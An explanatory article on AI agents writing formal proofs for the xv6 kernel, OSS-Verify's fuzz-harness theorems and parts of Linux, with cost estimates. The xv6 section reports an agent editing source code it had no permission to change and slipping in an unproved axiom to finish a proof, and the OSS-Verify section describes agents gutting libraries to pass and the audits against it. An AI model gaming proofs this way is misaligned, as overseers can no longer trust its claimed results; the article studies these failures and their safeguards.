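| Processes | `kill(0)` marked an unused process slot | A later process died immediately |
| Program loading | Did not clear the instruction cache | Core could run old code |
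| Serial port | Used two locks for one device | Buffer could overflow |
| Boot code | Did not turn on a page-table feature | Kernel could not handle the resulting traps |
| `grep` program | Stopped at any line of 1,023 bytes or more | Silently ignored the rest of the input |
| Sail model | Overwrote page-table entries without rechecking them | Could restore an entry that another core had removed |
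| Sail's Lean translation | Evaluated both sides of "and" and "or" | Wrong processor behaviour |

The boot bug had survived because people had tested xv6 only on QEMU, which turns that feature on by default. The RISC-V standard requires the kernel to turn it on.

The first bug in the table is a race in a function called `iput`. Each file has an inode, a numbered record on disk that describes it. While a file is in use, the kernel keeps a copy of the inode in memory and counts the references to that copy. When a process drops the last reference to a deleted file, `iput` marks the inode on disk as free. The old code did this before lowering the count, and for a moment in between it held no lock. Two processes could then interfere like this:

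1. Process 1 deletes a file. `iput` marks the inode on disk as free and releases its lock. The count is still 1.
2. Process 2 creates a file and receives the same inode number. It finds the old copy in memory, and the count rises to 2.
3. Process 2 deletes its new file. The count falls from 2 to 1. Since this isn't the last reference, `iput` doesn't free the inode.
4. Process 1 continues and lowers the count to 0. It has already done its freeing, so it does nothing more.

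The inode now looks occupied, but no file name or process refers to it, and the kernel can't reuse it until the machine restarts. An ordinary test would trigger this only if process 2 did all its work during process 1's brief gap.

The bug was exposed by the proof of another function, `ialloc`, which picks a free inode for a new file. The proof had to show that no other process could change the inode before `ialloc` finished, which was false with the old `iput`. The agent didn't find the cause. On one attempt it changed xv6's source code to make the proof easier, and on another it added the unproved statement as an axiom. Kaashoek and Zeldovich caught the code change because the agent had no permission to change the official code, and the added axiom because an automatic report listed every axiom behind the top theorem.

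Their fix lowers the count before freeing the inode. They weren't confident in it at first, because no other file-system code worked that way, but they adopted it once the whole proof succeeded.

### What people still had to do

Agents wrote the proofs well once a function had a clear specification and the invariants were settled. They were bad at choosing abstractions. For the file system, their specifications described the raw contents of disk blocks, and the proofs became too complicated to finish. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made the agents define files, directories and inodes as mathematical objects and state the specifications in those terms, and the agents then finished the proofs. People also had to design the concurrency invariants and decide which function owned which data.

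When the design was wrong, agents often kept working without getting closer to a proof. One agent, asked to prove that the kernel could safely run any user program, began an apparently endless list of possible instructions and memory contents. Another started rewriting every specification in the project to record which core was running. This could go on for days. The remedy was to stop the agent, discard its work and restart with a more precise goal. Support for page tables, the theorem about user programs, and crash consistency each took three attempts.

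Kaashoek and Zeldovich attribute these failures partly to their not having fully understood the problems they were setting, which seems fair. An agent's failed attempt was an easy way to find out what was wrong with a specification, but it still took an expert to recognise the failure and choose a better design.

Agents could sometimes do part of this work for one another. One agent spent about two days on the proof of the disk cache without making progress. A second agent reviewed its plans and found several deep flaws, and a third found more. After about ten rounds of review over a few hours, the first agent completed the proof in about two hours.

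The most worrying failure was a vacuous theorem. Late in the project, the agents had a proof of crash safety that Rocq accepted. But the theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk image, so it didn't cover anything a power failure might have done to the disk. An agent had recorded this problem in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. They learned of it only when they asked an agent to archive the documents of finished projects, and the agent replied that this one wasn't finished. The project ended up with 165,505 lines of such notes, which would have been impractical to read in full.

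### What it cost

The project took 102 days, including the time to build MachCSL. If both researchers had worked on it every day, that would be about 0.6 person-years, compared with about 20 for seL4's proof. They typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words, and the agents ran for 2,153 hours in total. These counts are slightly low because about 9 percent of the session records are missing.

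The Claude subscriptions cost less than \$3,000, not counting rented cloud machines or the researchers' time. The flat subscription price may not reflect what the computing cost to provide. The researchers were also unusually well prepared, since Kaashoek is one of xv6's authors and Zeldovich is an author of Anthropic's work on verifying existing libraries. A team new to both the code and the method would probably need much longer.

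### Where the 1.6 million lines went

The proof ratio of 240 counts every line of Rocq in the project, including generated files and proofs about user programs.

| Part of the project | Lines of Rocq | Lines per line of xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel specifications, invariants and proofs | 724,667 | 109 |
| Generated files | 331,166 | 50 |
| General framework | 265,349 | 40 |
| User programs and the console theorem | 263,801 | 40 |
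| Tests and other files | 12,457 | 2 |
| Total | 1,597,440 | 240 |

The fairest comparison with seL4's 23 is probably 109, although xv6's proof also has to cover several cores, interrupts and a file system.

Working with the binary accounts for at least a quarter of the total and perhaps as much as half. The Sail model, the copies of the compiled programs, the files that decode their instructions, the rules for each instruction and the supporting theory of the RISC-V architecture come to 403,000 lines, which is about 61 of the 240, or a quarter. A proof about C would avoid most of this but would need a formal description of C instead. The kernel's function proofs account for another 67, or about 51 lines per machine instruction. They would probably be shorter for C, but there is no C version to compare them with.

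Much of the rest comes from the agents often spelling out each proof step to make checking faster. Rocq has commands that search for a proof automatically, which save typing but take time to run. When an agent later moved the whole project to Lean, the result was about half as long, and Lean checked it about five times as fast. This suggests that a ratio of about 120 was possible for the same theorem.

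### Repairing the proof after a change

Adding one line of C can shift the address of almost everything after it in the binary, which breaks any proof that contains those addresses. People would be unlikely to agree to repair thousands of lines of proof after every compilation, but agents did it routinely.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof to a new version of xv6 26 times and could measure 25 of the updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the quickest took two minutes. The slowest took 12.2 hours because a new check in the C code changed a specification as well as the addresses. Together the updates used 1.8 percent of the project's agent time. The agents also wrote scripts that automated much of the address renumbering.

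Most of these updates were small, so they don't show that agents could handle a change like seL4's reply capabilities, which took a person-year of proof repair, with little effort. Changes to specifications and invariants were the slowest part of the xv6 project because each one affected many files. While working on the console theorem, the researchers and agents found weaknesses in the system-call specifications one at a time, and each round of revision took about an hour. One update to the Sail model, which required new page-table proofs, took 10.9 hours. Checking the whole proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

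### What remains unproved

The proof establishes no liveness properties, so it doesn't rule out a process waiting forever. Each function must take locks in a fixed order, which in practice prevents deadlocks among xv6's simple locks, but the top theorem doesn't guarantee that deadlocks can't happen. The kernel can still panic when it runs out of certain resources, such as space for inodes in memory.

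Non-interference is also unproved, so one process might be able to learn another's secrets. For example, the specification lets a request for memory fail at any time, so a kernel could meet the specification and still leak a password through the pattern of failures.

The memory model is weaker than the one in the CertiKOS proof but stronger than the RISC-V standard requires. The standard allows two writes by one core to become visible to other cores in the opposite order, unless a fence prevents it. The xv6 model excludes this reordering, so the theorem doesn't apply to processors that allow it.

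## Proving existing libraries from their fuzz tests

Before an agent could verify xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to decide what the kernel should do. Few open-source libraries have a formal specification, but many have fuzz tests, which look for inputs that crash the code. A library can't run by itself, so its developers write a harness, a small program that passes each input to the library's functions. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs these harnesses continuously for open-source projects. In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem announced OSS-Verify, a system that turns the harnesses into theorems.

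### From a harness to a theorem

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the system works:

1. OSS-Verify takes a library and a fuzz harness that its developers already maintain. The developers don't have to add anything.
2. A compiler turns both into a single RISC-V program. For C and C++ code it also inserts two error detectors. AddressSanitizer stops the program at an illegal memory access, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer stops it at undefined behaviour such as signed integer overflow.
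3. OSS-Verify combines this binary with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem automatically.
4. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and the proof checker examines it.
5. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. OSS-Verify then generates a new theorem about the patched program, and the agent proves that one.

For a binary $B$, the theorem is that for every input $x$,

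$$|x| < 64\ \text{MB} \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{every run of } B \text{ on } x \text{ exits normally}$$

"Every run" covers every operating system response that the model allows and every layout of the program's memory. Unlike the xv6 theorem, this theorem also rules out endless loops, because a program that loops forever doesn't exit.

The detectors make this theorem much stronger than it looks. Without its bounds check, the buffer program from the first section might read a byte that belongs to something else, return a wrong sum and exit normally. With AddressSanitizer, the same read stops the program, so the agent must prove that this read never happens. The detectors still miss some errors. AddressSanitizer surrounds each object with forbidden memory, but it doesn't detect a read that jumps over this memory into another object.

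Many harnesses also contain their own checks. One might compress the input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the input. Proving that this harness never fails establishes a round-trip property like lean-zip's, but for the compiled code of an existing library. If a harness has no such checks, proving that it never fails does not rule out most logic bugs, in which software breaks the rules it is supposed to follow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a library could accept expired security certificates without ever crashing.

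### Stopping the agent from gutting the program

An agent that is allowed to change the program can easily cheat by making every function in a library return immediately. The library then never crashes, and Rocq will accept a proof of that. OSS-Verify therefore penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for an audit.

The buffer program illustrates why the extra credit helps. Let $P$ be the version without the bounds check and $P'$ the patched version. The agent can prove that

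$$n \le len \;\Longrightarrow\; P'(b, n, len) = P(b, n, len)$$

so the patch changes only the runs that would have read outside the buffer. If the agent had instead replaced the program with one that always returned 0, it could not have proved this.

Penalties make cheating less rewarding but don't prevent it, so the audit has to catch whatever cheating remains. This is manageable because there are probably only hundreds of patches, which people can read, while nobody could read all of the proofs.

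### The size of the result

OSS-Verify proved theorems about 239 entry points in 123 libraries. An entry point is the function through which a fuzzer passes input to a harness. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which is a quarter of the 720 million lines that a proof of Linux would need at seL4's ratio of proof to code.

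The proofs cover much less code than that comparison suggests. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The function proofs for the xv6 kernel took about 51 lines per instruction. But one harness covering 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof, or roughly 1,600 per line of C, compared with 240 for xv6 and 23 for seL4. Much of that proof is probably about other code in the binary, such as the standard C library and the detectors' checks. Lim and colleagues say it would help to reuse proofs about shared code and to use fewer tokens per proof.

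The agent found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. OpenNET's examples include a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try because small inputs run faster. Suppose a program reserves 100 bytes of memory for each byte of input and stores the total in 32 bits. The total wraps around at about 43 MB, so the program reserves far too little memory. The theorem would not rule out a similar bug that first appeared at 70 MB, which is above its input limit. Raising the limit is easy, but the agent then has to prove the new theorem.

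If the agent patches a library, the theorem applies to the patched version, so users benefit only if they install the patch. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes and the specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. Lim and colleagues counted 32 libraries with public proofs.

### Safe to read once, unsafe to read twice

A fuzz harness uses a library in one particular way, and a theorem about the harness covers only that use. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented library that reads a stream of bytes in pieces. The function `h_open` creates a handle, which records the stream's length, `cap`, and the current position, `pos`. The function `h_read` copies up to `len` bytes into the caller's buffer. In simplified form it is:

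```
if pos >= cap then return 0
if len > cap then len := cap
copy len bytes, starting at position pos
pos := pos + len
```

The second line is wrong, because only `cap - pos` bytes remain in the stream.

The library's fuzz harness opens a handle, reads once and closes the handle. On that single read `pos` is 0, so `cap` and `cap - pos` are equal and the copy stays inside the stream. OSS-Verify can therefore prove that the harness never crashes. But a program that reads a 64-byte stream in two pieces goes wrong:

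1. The program asks for 40 bytes. The function copies bytes 0 to 39, and `pos` becomes 40.
2. The program asks for 40 more. Since 40 is less than 64, the function doesn't reduce the request.
3. The function copies bytes 40 to 79. The last 16 are outside the stream.

Programs normally use a function like this to read in pieces, so the fault is in the library, not the calling program.

To measure how much real harnesses leave out, Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries with public proofs. They counted the functions that each library offers to other programs, known as its API, and worked out what share of them appeared in the fuzz harness. They then did the same for new harnesses of their own. These are some of the results:

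| Library | Purpose | Lines of code | API functions in fuzz harness | API functions in new harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cJSON | Reads JSON data | 4,002 | 6.5% | 100% |
| bzip2 | Compresses files | 5,871 | 33.3% | 100% |
| zlib | Compresses data | 17,445 | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| libpcap | Captures network traffic | 46,453 | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| zstd | Compresses data | 50,891 | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| Varnish | Stores copies of web pages | 120,139 | 0.7% | 71.7% |

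The average for the fuzz harnesses is 22.1 percent, but three very small libraries raise it considerably, and the median is only 9.4 percent. These figures probably understate how much code the theorems cover, since one call to a parser can run a large part of a library. But a harness could also call every function in only one order.

Lim and colleagues also mention finding new bugs when they tested the libraries with their own harnesses. This suggests that the gap matters in practice, though they give no details of the bugs.

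Anthropic already accounts for most of this objection in describing its result. It limits the guarantee to the listed entry points and the modelled conditions, and, as EconoTimes notes, the guarantee doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries. Lim and colleagues worry that people will assume the proof covers all of a library labelled "verified", though they don't dispute the theorems. Smith's headline, in which Claude verifies "123 Open Source Libraries", could easily give that impression.

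Fuzz harnesses were still a sensible place to start, because nobody had to write a specification for any of the 123 libraries and even these narrow theorems exposed hundreds of bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, similarly think that AI-written formal proofs in general are very good at finding bugs but don't yet show whether the code is correct, and that the hard part is now deciding what to prove.

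### Harnesses that cover every legal order

Lim and colleagues propose keeping the theorem and changing the harness. Their "verification harness" treats its input as a list of commands. For the invented library, 0 means open, 1 means read and 2 means close, and a number follows each command. The input

$$0,\ 64,\ (64 \text{ bytes of data}),\ 1,\ 40,\ 1,\ 40$$

opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes from it twice. A theorem about every input is now a theorem about every sequence of commands, and this input makes it false. An agent that tried to prove it would run into the bug.

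The harness must also leave out illegal sequences. If it tried to read from a handle that it had already closed, the program might crash through no fault of the library. The harness therefore keeps track of whether a handle is open and skips any command that would break the rules. Lim and colleagues write the rules about order in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. The rule that a program may read only from an open handle is

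$$(\neg \text{read}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{open}) \ \land\ \mathbf{G}\big(\text{close} \to \mathbf{X}(\neg \text{read}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{open})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\mathbf{X}$ means "from the next step", and $p\ \mathbf{W}\ q$ means that $p$ holds until $q$ happens, or forever if $q$ never does. So no read comes before the first open, and after any close, none comes until the next open.

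Agents write these harnesses. One agent works out the rules from the library's code and documentation, another writes the harness, and a third writes the rules about order in temporal logic. A final stage checks that the harness and the formulas agree. The agents produced 234 formulas for the 29 libraries. The researchers reviewed every harness by hand and didn't have to rewrite any. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries, because each has more than 2,000 API functions and a harness covering them all would be too large to review properly.

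Even a verification harness may not cover every legal use. The one for the invented library stores each number in a single byte, so no stream is longer than 255 bytes. It also never has two handles open at once, although Lim and colleagues count that as legal. The original fuzz harness covers streams of almost 64 MB, so it could expose a bug in handling long streams that the verification harness would miss. Proving theorems about both harnesses would be better.

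### Why the new theorems are harder to prove

A fuzz harness usually makes a fixed series of calls, starting from a freshly initialised library. The agent still needs invariants for loops inside the library, but it can follow the calls one by one. A verification harness is itself a loop that can make calls in any legal order, and each call may depend on what earlier calls left behind. The agent therefore needs an invariant that describes every state the library can legally reach. For the invented library, the important part is

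$$I:\quad \text{no handle is open, or } \ 0 \le pos \le cap$$

The proof must show that each function preserves $I$. The faulty `h_read` does not, because two reads of 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream leave $pos = 80$. A corrected version limits $len$ to $cap - pos$, so $pos + len \le cap$ and $I$ still holds.

This invariant fits on one line, but an invariant for a real library would have to describe linked structures in memory, which part of the program owns each buffer, and what stage a connection or file has reached. The agent must prove all of this about machine code, which no longer has the original program's names and data types. Lim and colleagues expect that provers will need to recover some of this information from the source code. They also stress that someone has to state the invariants at the right level of abstraction, which the agents working on xv6 were bad at. They have released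 the harnesses as open challenges for other researchers to prove.

### From RISC-V to ordinary computers

OSS-Verify's model covers a single-threaded RISC-V program that carries its own copy of every library it uses, including musl, a small and simple standard C library. Leip quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that most users have x86 or ARM processors and load a different C library, glibc, when the program starts.

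A proof about the RISC-V version is still good evidence about an x86 version, because a missing bounds check in the source code usually affects both. But the C type `char` normally holds only non-negative numbers on RISC-V and can hold negative ones on x86, so the same comparison may give different results. Some libraries also contain separate code for each type of processor. One of the libraries with a public proof, simdjson, gets much of its speed this way.

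The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have begun to verify x86 programs directly. Leip's comparison of `strcmp`, a function that compares two strings, shows why this is harder than verifying RISC-V programs. In musl on RISC-V, the function has 14 instructions, 4 of them branches. The version that glibc selected on Zellic's test machine has 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps. Before a program's own code begins, glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V.

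Zellic and V12 started in mid-September 2026 and published their first result on 30 October. They used Lean to reason about a complete x86 program, including glibc, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. They proved that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. A run may still crash or get stuck while glibc is starting, but they also proved limits on what the program can do in that case, such as what it can print.

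The proof assumes that the processor matches the one in Zellic's test machine and that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory. Like OSS-Verify, it handles only single-threaded programs with their libraries built in. The result is for one program, compared with OSS-Verify's 239 entry points, so it shows that x86 proofs are possible but not yet that they take little effort.

Google has done similar work on 64-bit ARM, the architecture used in most phones. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified the compiled code of libsignal, the library behind the messaging app Signal, without modifying it. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The theorems concern security properties such as authentication, which a program can violate without crashing. They depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model, and people had to guide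 the agent that wrote the specifications.

### What "a verified library" means

OSS-Verify's public proof for OpenSSL shows that one program, which uses the library in a certain way and is compiled for RISC-V from a certain version of the source code, exits normally on every input under 64 MB. Calling OpenSSL a verified library would overstate this result, because the theorem doesn't cover a web server that calls other functions or calls the same ones in a different order.

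The label therefore means little without the harness, the property and the version of the code. Each release also requires updating the proof, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents did for xv6.

A stronger property also requires a better specification. Some libraries have a published standard that can serve as one, and the same project used such a standard to verify the Linux kernel's zlib code. For most libraries, it may be more practical to prove theorems about how particular programs use them. OSS-Verify needs only a harness, so the developers of a web server could write one that makes the same calls as their server and ask an agent to prove that the harness never crashes. The theorem would leave out most of the library but cover the part their users depend on.

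## Verifying the Linux kernel piece by piece

Nobody has verified the whole Linux kernel, but by late 2026 several teams had proved, or were trying to prove, theorems about parts of it. They mostly chose code that handles data from outside the kernel, because attackers can control that data.

One target was the kernel's zlib compression code. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the code conforms to its standard, RFC 1950. RFC 1950 defines the short header and checksum that wrap the compressed data, but leaves the usual compression method to a second standard, RFC 1951. How much the theorem establishes therefore depends on whether its specification includes both standards.

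WireGuard, which creates encrypted connections between computers, needs several separate proofs. Its protocol already has one, made with a tool called Tamarin, which covers the messages but not the C code that sends them. WireGuard's *Formal Verification* lists the proved properties, including forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals a long-term key still can't read earlier traffic. WireGuard author Donenfeld's *Formally Verified Cryptographic Primitive Implementations* (2018) describes integrating verified C code for Curve25519, the arithmetic behind the key exchange. Neither proof covers the kernel's handshake code, about 1,200 lines of C that authenticate the two computers and agree on keys.

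In the HighVoltage project, Galois and Math, Inc. are trying to prove that this handshake code is memory-safe and follows the protocol. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, the company is using Rocq with VST, an established framework for C, while Math, Inc. attempts the same proof in Lean. They aim to finish in days or weeks, whereas 1,200 lines would take nearly three person-years at seL4's rate. If the attempt fails, the teams plan to publish exactly what blocked them.

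### Binder and a camera parser

The company Runtime Verification has results for two other components. Binder carries messages between apps and system services on more than three billion Android devices, and its driver now has a Rust version. Safe Rust prevents illegal memory accesses, but a Rust program can still panic, and a panic in the kernel can bring down the whole device. Klaus (2026), in *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, describes a proof about Binder's deserialiser, which decodes the data that apps send. For any input bytes $b$,

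$$\text{parse}(b) \ \text{ returns a valid object or the error code EINVAL}$$

so no app can make the deserialiser panic. Binder's maintainer had suggested this property. The maintainer's second suggestion, that cleanup should release exactly the objects the driver had translated, remains unproved.

The tools Charon and Aeneas translate Rust into Lean, but Aeneas can't handle unions, which let a program read the same memory as several different types. The team therefore replaced Binder's union with a 40-byte array and functions that read each field at a fixed position. Compile-time checks confirm that these positions match the kernel's layout.

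The other component parses the data a USB camera sends to describe its video formats. The C version has had two serious memory bugs, one in 2008 and one in 2024, and attackers used the second to help unlock phones. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes rewriting this parser in safe Rust with help from AI models. A fuzzer gave both versions the same inputs until they agreed on all of 54,019 runs. The 2024 bug occurred because the C parser wrote more records than it had counted, and the team proved in Lean that the Rust parser never does this. An AI prover refuted the first statement of this lemma, which looked obviously true but failed if a counter overflowed. In August 2026, the proof of the full theorem, that valid input never causes a panic, still lacked four lemmas.

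### A proof checker inside the kernel

Linux already checks some programs for safety before running them. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. The kernel's eBPF verifier analyses each program and rejects it unless the analysis establishes that every memory access is safe and that the program terminates.

The verifier tracks the possible range of each value separately, so it rejects some safe programs. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer:

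1. The first record takes $u$ bytes, where $0 \le u \le 800$.
2. The second record starts at position $u$ and takes at most $800 - u$ bytes.
3. The verifier records only that $u$ and $800 - u$ each lie between 0 and 800, and concludes that the second record might end at byte 1,600.
4. It rejects the program, although $u + (800 - u)$ is always 800.

An extension called BCF lets the user supply the missing proof. If $P$ describes what must be true for the program to reach this point and $C$ is the safety condition, the kernel constructs

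$$\varphi = P \land \neg C$$

and accepts the memory access if the user proves that $\varphi$ can never be true. A solver outside the kernel finds the proof, and about 5,000 lines of C inside the kernel check it.

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in this checker while formalising it. The checker accepted some proof steps without checking them, and the researchers could forge proofs that would let unsafe programs into the kernel. They wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a proof only if $\varphi$ is impossible. They also proved that Keel's C code has no undefined behaviour or memory leaks, and that its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input. Keel is 1.3 times as fast as the old checker.

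After the safety checks, another part of the kernel compiles eBPF into machine code. Researchers have verified such a compiler for 32-bit RISC-V processors and used the same method to find more than 30 bugs in the kernel's existing eBPF compilers.

### Why the pieces don't add up

Each theorem assumes something that its proof does not establish:

| Proof | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| zlib | No interference from other threads, and hardware that works |
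| WireGuard protocol | Unbreakable encryption, and C code that follows the protocol |
| Binder deserialiser | A byte array that behaves like the original union, and an axiom about the sizes of types |
| Camera parser | Input that meets the parser's validity rules (and Linux still uses the C version) |
| Keel | An eBPF verifier that constructs the right $\varphi$, kernel functions that behave as specified, and a correct C compiler |

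They also assume that the rest of the kernel leaves the verified code's memory alone, and a proof about any one part of Linux holds on a real machine only if this is true. All kernel code runs in the same memory, so a stray write in any unverified driver can change Binder's data or Keel's instructions.

The 2024 camera bug is an example of a caller breaking a more specific assumption. The calling code counts the frame descriptions in the camera's data and allocates an array with room for $c$ records. The parser then writes $w$ records. Someone could prove the parser correct in isolation:

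$$\{\, w \le c \,\}\ \ \text{parse}\ \ \{\, \text{every write was inside the array} \,\}$$

Suppose a camera sends four frame descriptions, one of them with an undefined type.

1. The calling code doesn't count the undefined type, so $c = 3$.
2. The parser doesn't skip it, so $w = 4$.
3. The fourth record lands outside the array.

The theorem about the parser is still true, but it doesn't apply to this run because $w \le c$ is false. Trying to prove the calling code correct would have exposed the bug, because nobody could have proved that the precondition held.

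Rust's type system is supposed to enforce many preconditions. Rust drivers call the kernel's C code through interfaces marked as safe, which no safe Rust program should be able to misuse. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) used AI agents to audit these interfaces. The agents reported 15 defects, 11 of which could cause undefined behaviour, and the kernel's memory-error detector confirmed eight.

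Momeu and Sen illustrate this kind of defect with an SSH library outside the kernel. A function returns a string stored in a buffer, and the next call to that function frees the buffer. The interface doesn't express this rule in a form the Rust compiler can check, so a program with no unsafe code can read freed memory. More audits of the kernel would probably find more defects. When Momeu and Sen repeatedly audited another library, 15 of the 51 previously unpublished defects appeared in only one audit.

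These defects complicate Runtime Verification's plans. Klaus ran all 92,000 lines of the kernel's Rust through the first translation step, and 27 of the 28 whole-package failures occurred because the tools had no models of the kernel's shared Rust interfaces. Klaus regards supplying these models as a single mechanical task. But whoever writes them must decide what each interface guarantees, and if a model assumes a faulty interface is correct, the theorems about drivers that use that interface may not hold in the real kernel.

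### What makes Linux hard to verify

Most of Linux has no written specification. Verifiers can require new code to match the old, but this preserves the old code's mistakes. When the Rust and C camera parsers finally agreed, both were calculating the wrong size for some video frames. They multiplied bits per pixel by width and height in 32-bit arithmetic and then divided by 8. For a frame of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels at 32 bits each,

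$$32 \times 16384 \times 8192 = 2^{32}$$

which wraps around to 0, so the parser records a size of 0 instead of 512 MB. A proof that the two versions were equivalent would have succeeded.

Asking maintainers what to prove worked well for Binder but would be slow for the whole kernel. AI models can draft specifications, but *BODHI* (2026) reports that the best of 12 models in an earlier test got only 55.1 percent of 245 kernel specifications right on the first attempt. Newer models would probably do better, but the test used Hyperkernel, a kernel its designers had simplified for verification.

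Concurrency is also harder in Linux than in xv6. In the xv6 proof, taking a lock gives one core ownership of the data. Linux often uses a method called read-copy-update, in which readers take no lock. A core that wants to change a record does the following:

1. It makes a copy of the record and changes the copy.
2. It switches the shared pointer to the new copy in a single write.
3. It waits until every reader that might still be using the old record has finished.
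4. It frees the old record.

No core has sole ownership of the data, since some readers may be using the old record while others use the new one. The proof needs an invariant that tracks which readers started before the switch. All kernel code that follows the pointer must preserve this invariant, because a single reader that keeps the pointer too long makes step 4 unsafe.

Ordinary locks also come with rules that apply across the kernel. For example, code that holds a spinlock must not sleep. The Rust maintainers suggested proving that code follows this rule because their existing tool can't decide cases that depend on whether an attempt to take a lock succeeds.

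Linux is not written in standard C either. Its developers compile it with `-fno-strict-overflow`, which makes signed overflow wrap around instead of being undefined. Runtime Verification first compiled the camera parser without this option, and the result behaved differently from the kernel's version. A proof based on the standard's rules could likewise be about the wrong program. Many C functions in Linux also contain assembly instructions, which a model of C can't interpret. The prover must either assume a specification for each block of assembly or work with the compiled binary, as the xv6 proof does.

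The binary depends on thousands of build options, which add or remove code and change the layout of data structures. Just 300 independent yes-or-no options would allow $2^{300}$ kernels, or about $10^{90}$, and a proof about a binary covers only one of them. A proof about source code could cover many at once, but it would have to consider how the options interact. Verifying a few configurations, as seL4's developers do, is more practical. For Linux, one of these could be the kernel that a particular phone uses.

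Verifying a driver requires a model of its device. The models of xv6's serial ports, interrupt controller and disk take 4,535 lines, and testing still found mistakes in them. Linux supports thousands of devices, many of which run firmware whose source code only the manufacturer has. A proof can avoid modelling the firmware by assuming that the device may send any bytes. Such a proof can establish that a malicious camera can't corrupt the kernel, but not that a normal camera produces a picture. For devices that can write directly to memory, the proof must also show that Linux correctly programs the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach.

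All this code keeps changing, increasingly because of AI. For example, OpenAI's cyber model found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the kernel, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

Agents could probably keep up with the routine repairs. Updating the xv6 proof took an average of 1.6 hours of agent time. At that rate, the 19,671 commits in the two-week Linux 7.4 merge window would take about 31,000 hours, or roughly 90 agents working continuously throughout the window.

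Changes that affect several modules would be harder. For example, Kaashoek and Zeldovich removed a check on the number of arguments from xv6's program loader because the system call that uses the loader already makes that check. If a later patch called the loader from somewhere else without checking, the loader's proof would still succeed but the new caller's proof would fail, and someone would have to decide which module to change. In Linux, the two modules might have different maintainers.

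The proof tools change too. *KVerus* (2026) reports that the verification code for CortenMM, a memory-management system in Rust, needed eight updates in six months just to keep up with new versions of Verus.

### What a proof of all of Linux would cost

Multiplying Linux's 31.4 million lines of code by measured proof ratios gives a first estimate of the size of the proof:

| Source of the ratio | Lines of proof per line of code | Lines of proof for Linux |
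|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 23 | 720 million |
| xv6, kernel proofs only | 109 | 3.4 billion |
| xv6, whole project in Lean | About 120 | 3.8 billion |
| xv6, whole project in Rocq | 240 | 7.5 billion |
| One OSS-Verify harness | About 1,600 | 50 billion |

OSS-Verify's agents wrote 180 million lines in a few weeks, so 7.5 billion lines would take about 42 times as much work if each line took the same effort.

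Checking such a proof would be practical. Linux has about 4,717 times as much code as xv6, whose proof takes 81 minutes to check on a 24-core machine. At the same rate, checking a Linux proof would take 265 days on that machine, or 53 days at the speed of the Lean version. Computers can check most function proofs separately, so 100 such machines might finish in about 13 hours at the Lean version's speed. After a patch, they would only need to recheck the affected parts.

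The cost of writing the proof is harder to estimate. The xv6 project's subscriptions cost less than \$3,000, which scales to \$14 million for Linux, but the flat price probably leaves out most of the computing cost. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* also reports 171.8 billion tokens of cached input, about 2.5 billion of other input and 235 million of output. At \$0.50, \$5 and \$25 per million respectively, these would cost about \$104,000 for xv6, which scales to \$490 million for Linux. The two researchers' 102 days scale to about 2,600 person-years, or \$790 million at an assumed \$300,000 per person-year. A linear estimate is therefore about \$1.3 billion, not counting rented machines.

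In *Formal verification techniques*, a reader comment on the news site LWN, DemiMarie (2025) guessed that the effort would cost far more, "hundreds of billions of dollars, if not trillions". The comment came a year before agents verified xv6. DemiMarie reasoned that effort grows with the square of a module's size, although Linux is quite modular.

We can work out how large the modules would have to be for this guess to be right. Let $c$ be the cost of verifying xv6, and suppose Linux consists of independent modules, each $m$ times the size of xv6. There are $4717/m$ modules, and each costs $m^2 c$, so the total is

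$$\frac{4717}{m} \times m^2 c = 4717\,m\,c$$

This is $m$ times the linear estimate. A total of \$100 billion requires modules of about 520,000 lines ($m \approx 78$), and a total of \$1 trillion requires about 5.2 million lines per module. Most drivers are far smaller than that, so the guess looks too high for agent-written proofs.

The linear estimate is probably too low. xv6 has one configuration, few devices and no read-copy-update, and its verifiers already understood it thoroughly. A proof of Linux would also need specifications for thousands of components that no single person understands. The true figure could easily be ten times the linear estimate.

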